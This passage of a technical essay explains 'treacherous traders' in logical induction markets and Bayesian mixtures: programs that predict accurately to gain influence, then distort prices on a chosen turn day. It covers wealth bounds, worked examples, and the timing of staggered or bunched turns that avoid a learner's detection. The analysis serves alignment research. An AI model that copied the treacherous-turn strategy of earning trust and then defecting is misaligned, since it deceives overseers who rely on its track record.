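# Treacherous traders: earning wealth in a prediction market and spending it to distort beliefs

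## Markets as beliefs, and the trader that waits

A treacherous trader is a betting program that bets accurately for a long time, grows rich, and then spends its winnings to push a market price away from the truth. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the market as a mathematical model of how a reasoner with limited computing time could hold sensible degrees of belief about mathematics. Computer programs bet on logical sentences, and the prices are the reasoner's beliefs. Under the paper's algorithm for setting prices, a program that bets well has more to bet with and moves prices more, much as a successful hypothesis gains weight in a Bayesian mixture (a predictor that averages many hypotheses, each weighted by its prior times its past success). A program might therefore earn influence by being right, then use it to make a price wrong when a decision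 depends on that price.

### Why treat a belief as a price

If N is so large that nobody has computed the Nth digit of pi, and there is no known reason to favour any digit, then 10 percent seems like the right degree of belief that the digit is a 7. But ordinary probability theory rules this out, because a sentence must be at least as probable as any sentence that implies it. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, in the logician's sense that any statement implies a true one. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2 or, if it is another digit, just as sure that it is not a 7.

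Bayes' theorem does not help here, because it governs how beliefs change with new observations, and there is nothing to observe. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of a computer to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Someone who knows which program the computer runs, but not its input, lacks a fact about the world, while someone who knows both but has not had time to work through the program lacks only computation. They aim to give rules for the second person, whose uncertainty is purely logical.

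Their rules come from an old argument about betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the person accepting them but together lose that person money whatever happens. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it stays dry. They will spend $1.20 on the pair and get back exactly $1. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used the threat of such losses to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability.

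The argument sets too strict a standard for mathematics. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted that the bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks, so a reasoner safe from every Dutch book would have to know all of logic. Garrabrant and colleagues require the reasoner to be safe only from bookies whose strategies a reasonably fast program can produce, and only from losses that keep growing forever. A belief of 10 percent in the 7 can meet this weaker standard, as long as no fast program can find a way to profit from it repeatedly.

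### The life of one share

A share in "the Nth digit of pi is a 7" pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner's degree of belief is 10 percent, the price is 10 cents, and the reasoner must both buy and sell at that price. Because the reasoner must do both, somebody has a reason to trade whenever the price is too high or too low. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe such a price as a stance on which bets are desirable.

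It also ties prices to one another. In an example from *market logic i*, a share in a sentence costs 50 cents and a share in its negation costs 45. Whoever buys both pays 95 cents and is sure to get a dollar back, since one of the two must be true. Such trades push the two prices towards a total of one dollar, just as the probabilities of a sentence and its negation should add up to one.

A trader is a program that calculates each day how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, using that day's prices and all earlier ones. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices, so it may buy less and less as a price climbs towards 50 cents, but it may not jump from buying to selling when the price gets there. A trader may sell a share it does not own, but it then owes a dollar if the sentence is true.

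Each day, a deductive process adds proved sentences to a published list and never removes any. In the standard example of Garrabrant and colleagues, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Some short theorems have only extremely long proofs, so the sentence about the Nth digit can trade for a very long time before anything on the list bears on it. Until then, its price should stay near 10 cents if no fast method of guessing such digits exists.

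Garrabrant and colleagues value a share whose sentence is still unsettled by using what can be called plausible worlds. A plausible world is an assignment of true and false to all sentences that fits what the deductive process has published so far. The assignment must respect words like "and", "or" and "not" and make every published sentence true, but it may contain contradictions that nobody has yet exposed. A world in which the Nth digit is both a 7 and a 3 can be plausible until the process publishes something that rules out the combination. The requirement is deliberately weak because a reasoner with limited time can check a finite piece of a world for this kind of consistency but cannot, in general, check for hidden contradictions.

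Suppose a trader starts with 50 dollars and buys 100 shares at 10 cents each, for 10 dollars in total. It gains 90 dollars in plausible worlds where the digit is a 7 and loses 10 dollars in the others. Its spendable wealth is its starting budget plus its gain or loss in the worst plausible world, which comes to 40 dollars. If the price later rises to 30 cents, its spendable wealth stays at 40 dollars until it sells. Selling all 100 shares at that price gives it a profit of 20 dollars in every world and raises its spendable wealth to 70 dollars.

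If the trader holds its shares instead, it has to wait for settlement. When the process eventually publishes "the Nth digit of pi is not a 7", every world in which that digit is a 7 drops out, the shares become worthless, and the trader has permanently lost its 10 dollars. A trader that had sold the same 100 shares at 10 cents would now have a sure profit of 10 dollars, because it could no longer owe 100 dollars.

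A bet can also pay off before any of its shares settles. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine two sentences. The axioms prove that at least one of them is true but can't prove either one. A trader buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents, for a total of 5 dollars. Once the process publishes "one or the other", the holding is worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world. The trader has then gained at least 5 dollars, though the process may never decide either sentence.

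### The criterion

The logical induction criterion requires that no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited money from the market while risking only a limited amount. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that meets this requirement. The formal version needs two definitions.

A trader is efficiently computable if a program can produce its orders for day n in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n. With the polynomial $n^3$, for instance, the limit rises from a thousand steps on day 10 to a billion on day 1,000. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter notion of efficiency would give a faster but less capable reasoner.

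For exploitation, write $T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})$ for the trader's purchases and sales on day $i$ at the market's prices $\overline{\mathbb{P}}$, together with the cash that it paid or received for them. Write $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$ for the set of worlds that are plausible on day $n$, and $\mathbb{W}(\cdot)$ for the value of a holding in world $\mathbb{W}$, where each share counts as one dollar or zero. The trader exploits the market if the set

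$$\Big\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big) \;:\; n \in \mathbb{N}^+,\ \mathbb{W} \in \mathcal{PC}(D_n) \Big\}$$

has a lower bound and no upper bound. The set collects every value that the trader's accumulated position could have, on any day and in any world still plausible on that day. A lower bound means that its possible losses never pass some fixed sum. The lack of an upper bound means that its possible gains pass every sum eventually. A market is a logical inductor, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

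Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the definition with a market that keeps "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader buys one share every day. Suppose the process publishes the sentence on day 100. Until then, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, where the trader's losses reach almost 50 dollars. From day 100 on, every share is worth a dollar in all plausible worlds, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. The market fails the test because the trader can gain without limit while risking only a limited loss.

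A trader exploits the market only if its winnings have no upper bound, so a trader that wins a million dollars and then stops, or throws the money away, has not exploited it. The criterion does not prevent a trader from winning a finite fortune, which is all a treacherous trader needs.

### Earning, waiting, spending

A treacherous trader's career has three phases. In the first, it earns money. For example, its program may contain a quick way to recognise some family of true sentences that the market sells at 60 cents. It buys them and makes 40 cents on each when it settles. In the second phase, it has money but does no harm. It may keep betting accurately or simply hold what it has. Then, on a day its program fixes in advance, called the turn, it stops betting accurately and starts spending its money on bets it will lose. If the Nth digit of pi is a 3, it buys shares in "the Nth digit of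 pi is a 7" at 20 cents, then 50, then 90, even though each share will lose its full purchase price at settlement.

Such traders certainly exist. Any accurate, efficiently computable trader becomes one if we add an instruction to ignore the rest of its program after day one million and buy falsehoods. The new program is still efficiently computable, because comparing the date with a fixed number takes hardly any extra time. The continuity condition also allows the switch, because it restricts only how a day's orders respond to prices, and orders can change completely from one day to the next.

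Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm works through a list that contains every efficiently computable trader at least once. To compile the list, they pair every possible program with every possible polynomial time limit, and a program that overruns its limit places no orders. They don't screen out programs that will turn treacherous. The list therefore contains the accurate trader and, for every day and every target sentence, a version of it that turns on that day and targets that sentence. It also contains versions that turn on the same day as these but sell the shares that the others buy. The accurate trader, which lacks the extra instruction to turn, is the honest twin of all these versions, and each version's bets are identical to its bets until that version turns.

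A treacherous trader does not need goals. It can be a twenty-line program that includes the date on which it will start distorting prices. Discussions of similar dangers in other predictors often start from an agent with its own aims. *Open question*, for example, describes a "daemon" that predicts well because it has perhaps realised that only good predictors survive, and that later issues false predictions to further its goals. Goals can help a trader choose when to turn and which sentence to target. A program that makes both choices arbitrarily will mostly waste its money on prices that nobody is using.

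Limiting traders' influence would also limit the logical inductor's access to what they know. According to *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, traders can work out some facts about computations before the inductor does, and at first the inductor can use those facts only through "messages", which are the trades. The post illustrates this dependence with a toy model. An agent needs a rocket design, and a design works only if its hash (a scrambled digest that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse) begins with 100 zeros. The agent can check a design but cannot find one. A second agent has two working designs, one harmless and one that serves its own ends, and it offers the second. The first agent checks the zeros and accepts, because it cares more about having a working rocket than about having a harmless one. If it could see what the second agent sees, it could ignore the offer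 and choose a design for itself.

### How much influence

The existence of treacherous traders therefore matters less than how much money they have when they turn and what that money buys. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) considered a market in which a single trader starts with most of the wealth, and asked what that trader could do to an agent that decides by the market's prices. In the comments, Sam Eisenstat compared this to worst-case analysis, which he said is often necessary because the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to work out precisely. He expected the problems it finds to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, but called that a difficult question. A treacherous trader, by contrast, has to earn its wealth in competition with the other traders.

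Until a treacherous trader turns, it holds the same shares as its honest twin and makes the same proportional profit, so accurate betting gives neither a lead. The treacherous trader could get ahead only if it started with a larger budget, or if the best bettors tended to be the ones that turn.

How far the trader's wealth can move a price, and for how many days, depends on how much money is on the other side and how the algorithm turns orders into prices. A trader who buys overpriced shares offers a profit to anyone willing to sell them, and the honest twin, which has equal wealth, may be among the sellers.

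The criterion applies to an endless run of days and permits any finite amount of error along the way, so it does not guarantee that the price on any particular day is accurate. Someone who consults the market only once, before an irreversible decision, needs that guarantee.

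## How accurate bets become weight: the Bayesian case

In a Bayesian mixture, we can calculate exactly how much weight a treacherous hypothesis earns and how wrong it makes the prediction on the day it turns. The same calculation applies to a market whose traders all size their bets by the Kelly criterion. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that the price in such a market is the mixture's prediction, and each trader's fraction of the money is the weight of a hypothesis. A logical inductor sets prices in a more complicated way, so we use this simpler market to see what accurate betting earns.

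### Betting in proportion to belief

A gambler maximises expected profit by staking everything on every favourable bet. Over many bets this leads almost surely to bankruptcy, because a single loss takes the whole fortune. Under John Kelly's rule, published in 1956, the bettor chooses the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, which also maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. If nobody takes a commission, the bettor does this by dividing all its money among the possible outcomes in proportion to its own probabilities, whatever the prices are.

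Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, gives an example with two forecasters of a basketball game. Bob thinks the home team has an 80 percent chance of winning, Alice thinks 50 percent, and each has $50. Bob therefore spends $40 on shares that pay $1 if the home team wins and $10 on shares that pay $1 if it loses, while Alice spends $25 on each kind. If a "win" share costs 65 cents and a "loss" share 35 cents, Bob gets about 61.5 "win" shares and 28.6 "loss" shares, and Alice gets about 38.5 and 71.4. Either result then pays out $100 in total, the amount they put in. Only a "win" price of 65 cents makes this true, so it is the market price. It matches the average of their estimates, 65 percent, because they have equal amounts of money.

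The general case works the same way. Let trader $i$ hold a fraction $w_i$ of all the money and give the event a probability $p_i$, and let $m$ be the price. The trader spends $p_i w_i$ on shares in the event at $m$ each, so if the event happens it ends up with $p_i w_i / m$. The market only moves money between traders, so their new fractions must still add up to one:

$$\sum_i \frac{p_i w_i}{m} = 1, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad m = \sum_i w_i\, p_i .$$

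The price is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. After the event, trader $i$ holds

$$w_i' = w_i \cdot \frac{p_i}{m} .$$

This is Bayes' rule, which multiplies a hypothesis's prior weight by the probability it assigned to the outcome, then divides by the probability the whole mixture assigned to that outcome. If the event does not happen, the same formula applies with $1 - p_i$ and $1 - m$ in place of $p_i$ and $m$.

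Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 such traders with equal starting wealth. Each trader had a fixed, randomly chosen belief about how often an event would occur. After 15 rounds, in which the event occurred 10 times, traders whose belief was near two thirds held most of the money. The distribution of wealth almost perfectly matched what a Bayesian would have computed from the same 15 observations. The market came to reflect the event's frequency, though no trader's belief changed, because money moved from the inaccurate traders to the accurate ones.

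Their model assumes that traders ignore their own effect on the price, which is a strange assumption about a trader that owns most of the market. It also assumes that every bet settles before the next round begins. Beuoy drops this second assumption. In his example, Bob lowers his estimate to 50 percent after the first quarter, and the market price falls from 65 to 50 cents. At the new price, Bob's holdings are worth about $45 and Alice's about $55, so Beuoy counts Bob as the less credible forecaster with three quarters of the game still to play. The price is still a weighted average of beliefs, but each weight is now the value of a trader's holdings at current prices. A trader can therefore gain influence from price movements alone, before any bet settles. Spendable wealth in a logical inductor is a stricter measure because it counts holdings at their value in the worst plausible world.

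### A fixed budget for error

Log loss measures how badly a forecast did. If a forecaster gave probability $q$ to what then happened, the log loss is $\ln(1/q)$. This is 0.01 for a forecast of 0.99, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01.

Let $L$ be the market's total log loss over some number of rounds, and $L_i$ the total for trader $i$. Each round multiplies the trader's fraction of the money by its probability for what happened, divided by the market's. The logarithm of that factor is the market's loss in the round minus the trader's. Adding up all the rounds, the trader ends with $w_i e^{L - L_i}$, where $w_i$ is now its starting fraction. But no trader can own more than all the money, so this quantity is at most one. Taking logarithms gives

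$$L \;\le\; L_i + \ln\frac{1}{w_i} .$$

The market's total excess loss over any trader is therefore at most the logarithm of one over that trader's starting fraction. For a trader that starts with 1 percent, the limit is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, however long the market runs. Beygelzimer and colleagues stress that the bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an adversary.

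*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) derives the same bound without mentioning money. The probability that a mixture gives to a whole sequence of observations is a sum with one term per hypothesis. Each term is the hypothesis's prior weight times the probability it gave to the sequence. The sum is at least as large as any single term, and taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives the inequality above.

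The best-known application is Solomonoff's predictor, an idealised mixture of all hypotheses that a program can express, with more weight on the simpler ones. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) explains that the expected excess loss per observation shrinks towards zero, because the limit on the total excess does not grow with the number of observations. That limit can still be large. In the version that Poland and Hutter describe in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* (2004), a hypothesis whose shortest description takes $K$ bits gets weight $2^{-K}$. If the accurate hypothesis needs 1,000 bits, the limit is $1{,}000 \times \ln 2$, which allows a thousand days on which the mixture gives a probability of only 0.5 to an outcome the accurate hypothesis was sure of.

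A cleverer way of combining the hypotheses would not remove this loss. Hutter proves in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that the bounds for Bayesian mixtures are tight and that no other predictor can have significantly smaller ones.

### Twenty good days and one bad one

In an example market, an honest trader starts with 1 percent of the money, a treacherous trader starts with 10 percent, and a crowd that always assigns probability 0.5 holds the other 89 percent. For 20 days, the honest and treacherous traders both assign probability 0.9 to the outcome that then occurs. Each day their wealth grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, relative to the crowd's. After 20 days the factor is $1.8^{20}$, about 127,000, and the crowd has almost nothing left.

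On day 21 the treacherous trader begins its betrayal by assigning a probability of 0.01 to an event that the honest trader puts at 0.99, and the event happens. On day 22 the two traders disagree in the same way, and the honest one is right again.

| Day | Honest trader's wealth | Treacherous trader's wealth | Crowd's wealth | Price of what happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 89% | 0.54 |
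| 6 | 6% | 64% | 30% | 0.78 |
| 11 | 9% | 89% | 2% | 0.89 |
| 21 (the turn) | 9% | 91% | 0.006% | 0.10 |
| 22 | 91% | 9% | 0.03% | 0.90 |

The wealth figures are for the start of each day. The market price of the outcome that occurred was almost 0.90 on day 20 and 0.10 on day 21. Before day 21, nothing in the record distinguished the two traders, so studying their past bets would have given no warning. The treacherous trader lost nine tenths of its money by turning, nearly all of it to the honest trader, and by day 22 the price was back at 0.90.

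Over the whole run, the market loses about 4.60 more than the honest trader, almost the full budget of 4.605. Of this excess, 2.21 comes in the first 20 days, because the crowd's money holds the price too close to 0.5. Another 2.30 comes on the day of the turn and 0.10 on the day after. From then on, neither the crowd nor the treacherous trader can do noticeable harm.

The bound also applies if we start counting on day 21. By then the honest trader holds about one eleventh of the money, so from that day on the market can lose at most $\ln 11$, or 2.4, more than the honest trader does. The 20 days of accurate trading have reduced the possible future damage, since the crowd has lost nearly all its money and the honest trader's share has risen from 1 percent to 9. But they have also left the treacherous trader able to do nearly all the remaining damage at once.

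The two traders assign a probability of 0.9 to each call, so they should miss about 2 calls in 20. A perfect run of 20 therefore overstates their likely gains. With 18 correct calls and 2 misses, their wealth would grow about 1,600-fold relative to the crowd's. The crowd would keep about half a percent of the money, and the treacherous trader would still be ten times as rich as the honest one.

### The starting ratio decides

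If both traders start with 1 percent instead, the 20 good days leave each with almost exactly half the money. On day 21 the price is 0.50, and afterwards the honest trader holds about 99 percent. The treacherous trader makes the same bets over those 20 days as in the first run, and its wealth grows by the same factor relative to the crowd's, but it does much less harm because the honest trader is richer this time.

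While the two traders make identical bets, the ratio of their wealth stays the same. Once the crowd has negligible wealth, that ratio determines the price on the day of the turn. It also determines how long recovery takes, because each day that one trader says 0.99 and the other says 0.01, the ratio changes by a factor of 99 in favour of whichever is right.

| Treacherous to honest wealth at the start | Price of the truth on the day of the turn | One day later | Two days later |
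|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A longer record of accuracy would change none of these rows, so the mixture would be in serious danger only if an exact honest twin started with much less weight.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) makes the same observation about a more realistic pair of hypotheses. Under one theory, a variable is 1 when harm has occurred, and under the other, it is 1 when somebody has recorded harm. While the recording works, the two theories predict the same data, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value. The paper concludes that we should not expect the first theory to prevail, even if the records contain no mistakes.

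In their case, unlike in the numerical example, the recording can fail. The data then come from the faulty records, and the second theory gains weight just when it becomes misleading. The equivalent in a betting market would be a wrong settlement, which would pay the treacherous trader for its false bets. The honest trader recovers on day 22 only because the market paid out on what really happened. A deductive process that publishes only proved sentences protects against wrong settlements, provided the axioms are sound.

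The ratio stays fixed only if the two traders make the same bets day by day; equal average accuracy is not enough. In Beuoy's game, Bob's estimates for the four quarters are 80, 50, 50 and 80 percent, while Alice's are 50, 50, 80 and 80. The home team wins, and the two traders have the same average log loss. Yet Bob loses $9.45 to Alice because she reaches each new estimate before he does.

Luck can also move the ratio. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the true theory gives the first observation a probability of only $\delta$ and a rival gives it a probability of 1. If that observation occurs, the true theory's weight falls to roughly $\delta$ times what it was, and it never recovers, because the two theories agree on everything afterwards. With $\delta$ at one tenth and a prior weight of 1 percent, the true theory would stay at about 0.1 percent. A treacherous hypothesis could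 gain its lead from one such lucky guess, long before the turn.

But the more valuable such luck would be, the rarer it is. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the weight of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight. A true theory that starts at 1 percent therefore has at most a one in ten chance of ever dropping below 0.1 percent. The proof shows that one over the true theory's weight behaves like the price of a stock that nobody could expect to make money by holding.

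The honest trader can also fall behind in a more ordinary way, by betting too cautiously. Many gamblers stake only part of what the Kelly criterion recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that such a trader behaves like a full Kelly bettor whose belief lies between the trader's own and the market's. It therefore earns less from being right, and its influence on the price is its wealth multiplied by the fraction of the Kelly stake it bets. If the honest and treacherous traders are equally rich on the day of the turn, but the honest one bets only a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price of the true outcome is 0.17 instead of 0.50. Beygelzimer and colleagues also warn that once some traders depart from the Kelly rule, a trader who follows it may collect the money despite having a worse prediction record. A hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture cannot bet too little, because the mixture sets its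 weight.

### Many turns on many days

In the examples so far, a single trader has done all its damage in a day or two. A collection of hypotheses can make the damage last longer if they turn treacherous on different days. Poland and Hutter give an example of this in its purest form, although they devised it to compare two prediction methods and do not mention treachery.

A mixture starts with equal weight on 100 hypotheses about a sequence that in fact consists only of ones. The one honest hypothesis always predicts a one. Each of the 99 treacherous hypotheses predicts ones until its switching day and zeros from then on, with one hypothesis switching on each day from 1 to 99. On day 1, one hypothesis predicts a zero, so the mixture gives the true symbol a probability of 0.99. That hypothesis loses all its weight, and on day 2 one of the remaining 99 is wrong. By day 90 only 11 are left,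 and the mixture gives a one a probability of 0.91. On day 99 only the honest hypothesis and one treacherous hypothesis remain, so the probability is 0.50. After that the mixture makes no more errors. Its total log loss is exactly $\ln 100$, the maximum possible when a hypothesis that always predicts correctly starts with 1 percent of the weight.

Unequal weights would spread the loss differently. Suppose treacherous hypotheses with half of the total weight turn on the first day, others with a quarter on the second, others with an eighth on the third, and so on. Each failure doubles the relative weight of the remaining hypotheses, so the group that turns next always holds half of the mixture. If the honest hypothesis starts with 1 percent of the weight, the true symbol can get a probability of 0.50 on each of six days before the honest hypothesis has too much weight for a seventh. With the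 same starting weight, the probability could instead be 0.90 for 43 days, 0.99 for 458 days, or 0.01 for one day.

An attacker can therefore cause either one severe error or many mild ones, and the honest hypothesis's prior weight determines how many mild errors are equivalent to one severe error. The severe error is worse for someone who relies on the mixture for one crucial decision. Many mild errors are worse for a user who needs the prediction every day. They are also worse for a predictor that asks for help when its leading hypotheses disagree, like the one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), because each new turn can force another request.

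Staggered turns cause far larger losses for a predictor that relies on the best single hypothesis than for one that averages over hypotheses, as Poland and Hutter's example was meant to show. For each possible next symbol, their predictor finds the best hypothesis that fits the record with that symbol added. On each of the first 99 days, the honest hypothesis fits a one and the hypothesis about to turn fits a zero. The two have equal weight, so the predictor gives each symbol 0.50. Its log loss adds up to about 69, fifteen times the mixture's. In general, such a predictor's error can grow in proportion to one over the honest hypothesis's weight, while the mixture's grows only with the logarithm of that quantity. The mixture has the better bound because its prediction depends on how many hypotheses still agree with the honest one.

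In a discussion of learners that can ask for help, commenters on Michael Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) disagreed about whether treacherous hypotheses would spread out their turns in this way, and nobody had a proof. If the hypotheses contain agents with goals, each agent would like to turn on a day when a false prediction has large effects. An agent that turns on a day when the effects are small weakens the learner's defences for the others but gains little itself, which is a reason to expect turns to bunch together. But the learner may also be likely to notice the disagreement on a day that many agents choose, so a quieter day could be a better opportunity.

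In a plain mixture with no way to ask for help, the second consideration does not apply, and agents with a common target do best to turn together, because the error in the prediction depends on the combined weight of all the hypotheses that turn that day. Turning together also eliminates them faster, since a single observation refutes them all.

### What the bound assumes

The bound compares the mixture with the hypotheses it contains. If one of them is accurate, the mixture must become accurate too. But if the best of them is poor, the bound allows the mixture to be poor forever. If every accurate hypothesis will later turn treacherous, the bound guarantees only that the mixture will do about as well as one of those hypotheses.

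Bengio and colleagues show that weight can be a poor guide to accuracy when the mixture doesn't include the true theory. Suppose a coin is fair, but one theory gives heads a probability of, say, 0.6 and the other gives it 0.4. Each head multiplies the ratio of their weights by 1.5 and each tail divides it by 1.5, so the ratio wanders at random and never settles. Over an unlimited number of tosses, each theory will hold nearly all the weight infinitely often. A surplus of 12 heads is enough to put the first theory ahead by about 130 to 1, even though both are equally wrong.

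When the mixture does contain the truth, a stronger result holds. Poland and Hutter cite a theorem of Solomonoff's that bounds the squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones. The expected sum of these squared differences over all time is at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the truth. If $w$ is 1 percent, the mixture would miss the true probability by more than 0.5 on at most about 18 days, on average. The theorem does not restrict which days those are.

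That is a serious gap, because log loss doesn't account for the stakes. A price of 0.10 on something true gives a log loss of 2.3 whether the question is about tomorrow's drizzle or the safety of a reactor that somebody is about to switch on. Hutter extends the guarantees to other measures of loss, which can count money or damage directly, and the total extra loss compared with a predictor who knows the truth is again small. But that total is small only relative to the loss a single decision can cause. If one decision carries a million times the usual stakes, getting it wrong does as much damage as a million ordinary errors.

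*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a related weakness in a method for controlling AI systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Developers often penalise such a system for departing from a trusted model, and they measure the departure with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a quantity built from log loss. The paper proves that this penalty does not reliably control an advanced system if the trusted model is a Bayesian predictor of how some trusted party would act. A system can apparently stay close to the trusted model by this measure and still behave very differently. The systems of the time were too weak to show exactly this failure, but an experiment with a language model gave some evidence that the result matters in practice.

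In the Bayesian case, the price on any single day can't fall below the honest trader's fraction of the money times the honest trader's probability, because the price is an average weighted by wealth. On day 21 of the example, that floor is 0.09, and the price would have fallen no further even if the treacherous trader had bet everything it owned on the false outcome. An engineer who switches on the reactor only if the market's probability of an accident is below 5 percent would have left it off that day, but one who accepts anything below 20 percent would have switched it on.

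## How a logical inductor sets prices and budgets its traders

In the Kelly market, every trader bets all its money every round, so its wealth determines its influence. In Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm for a logical inductor, each trader's program decides how much to order, and the trader's wealth only sets an upper limit. The algorithm has three subroutines. MarketMaker chooses the day's prices, Budgeter keeps each trader from losing more than it has, and TradingFirm adds up all the traders' orders, giving less weight to traders further down its list.

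### MarketMaker

Before the day's prices are set, a trader submits a rule that gives its order at every possible price, such as "buy 3 × (0.9 − p) shares, where p is the price". Under this rule, the trader buys 1.2 shares at 50 cents, buys none at 90 cents, and sells above 90 cents. MarketMaker then uses the traders' rules to choose the prices.

Suppose a second trader's rule is "buy 0.5 − p shares". The two rules add up to an order for 3.2 − 4p shares, which is zero at a price of 80 cents. At that price, the first trader buys 0.3 of a share and the second sells 0.3. MarketMaker passes the first trader's money to the second and neither gains nor loses money itself.

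If the traders' combined order is still to buy at a price of one dollar, MarketMaker sets the price at one dollar, and the traders pay that for something that can never be worth more. If the combined order is still to sell at a price of zero, MarketMaker sets the price at zero, and the traders receive nothing for what they sell. The combined order can't make money in either case.

With many sentences the problem is harder, because the order for one sentence may depend on the prices of others. Write $P(\varphi)$ for the price of a sentence $\varphi$, and $T(P)[\varphi]$ for the number of its shares that the traders order at the prices $P$. Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjustment that raises the price of whatever the traders want to buy and lowers the price of whatever they want to sell, without leaving the range from 0 to 1:

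$$\text{fix}(P)(\varphi) = \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ P(\varphi) + T(P)[\varphi])\big).$$

MarketMaker needs prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. At such prices, the traders buy shares of a sentence only if its price is exactly one dollar, and sell them only if its price is exactly zero. Such prices exist because, by Brouwer's fixed point theorem, any continuous map from a finite-dimensional cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. Here the cube has one dimension for each sentence, and each of its points is a full list of prices.

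The theorem requires orders to vary continuously with prices. Consider a trader that buys one share below 50 cents and sells one share at 50 cents or above. At 49 cents it stands to gain 51 cents if the sentence is true, and at 50 cents it stands to gain 50 cents if the sentence is false. No price brings its possible gain close to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sentence, "my price is less than 50 cents", on which this trader would win every time. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and the trader has bought it; otherwise, the sentence is false and the trader has sold it. A trader that switches continuously from buying to selling must place an order of zero at some price in between, and MarketMaker can choose that price. The simplified market in *market logic i* relaxes the condition slightly, letting a trader switch abruptly from buying to selling at 3 cents as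 long as its behaviour at exactly 3 cents is indeterminate.

An exact solution may involve irrational prices, which a computer can't write down in full. MarketMaker therefore tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the combined order $T_n$ on day $n$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{W}(T_n) \le 2^{-n} \quad\text{for every world } \mathbb{W}.$$

The traders together can gain at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, and less than one dollar over all time.

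This limit holds for every assignment of true and false to the sentences, even those that published proofs have ruled out, because MarketMaker does not use the proofs. The proofs affect prices only through Budgeter, which uses them to decide how much each trader may risk. MarketMaker also uses only the current day's rules. The market-maker in *market logic i* has the same limitation, since it predicts the day's combined trades perfectly but not those of later days. Neither can prepare for a trader's turn, even if the trader's program contains the date of the turn.

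### Budgeter

Because MarketMaker limits only the combined gain, one trader can win a fortune if others lose one. Unlimited losses would therefore be dangerous. A foolish trader's growing losses could cancel a clever trader's growing gains, so the total would stay near zero while the clever trader exploited the market. Budgeter prevents this by giving the trader a budget of $b$ dollars, where $b$ is a whole number. For each plausible world $\mathbb{W}$, let $\text{loss}(\mathbb{W})$ be what the day's order would lose there, and let $\text{funds}(\mathbb{W})$ be $b$ plus the trader's net gain there from all earlier days. Budgeter multiplies the order by

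$$\min_{\mathbb{W}}\ \frac{1}{\max\big(1,\ \text{loss}(\mathbb{W})\,/\,\text{funds}(\mathbb{W})\big)}.$$

If the trader can cover the loss in every plausible world, the order goes through unchanged. If the trader would lose 30 dollars in some plausible world but has only 10, the ratio of loss to funds is 3, and Budgeter cuts the order to a third of its size. Taking the minimum applies the largest cut that any plausible world requires, so the trader never falls below $-b$ in any of them.

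Budgeter does this calculation separately for each world, so a trader can risk money that it has only in some worlds, as long as it can lose that money only in those worlds. The trader in the earlier example, which spent 10 of its 50 dollars on 100 shares, can risk only the remaining 40 dollars on an unrelated sentence. But it can sell all 100 shares at 30 cents each, because the sale loses 70 dollars only in worlds where the original sentence is true, and in those worlds the trader has 140 dollars. Budgeter does not limit how many shares a trader buys in a sentence that has already been proved, because the purchase cannot lose money in any plausible world.

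The formula applies only while the trader's original orders, before any cuts, would have kept the value of its holdings above $-b$ in every plausible world. Once those orders would have taken that value to $-b$ or lower in any plausible world, Budgeter cancels all the trader's later orders. A trader can therefore stake its whole budget only once, and even if that bet wins, it never trades on that budget again. A treacherous trader can spend all its money distorting a price for one day, but to distort it for a week, it must keep some money back every day until the last.

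*market logic i* uses a simpler, stricter rule. Anyone who sells a share short must keep a full dollar in cash against it, whatever else they own. Budgeter gives credit for holdings that cover one another's losses, such as shares in two sentences when the deductive process has published that at least one is true.

### TradingFirm

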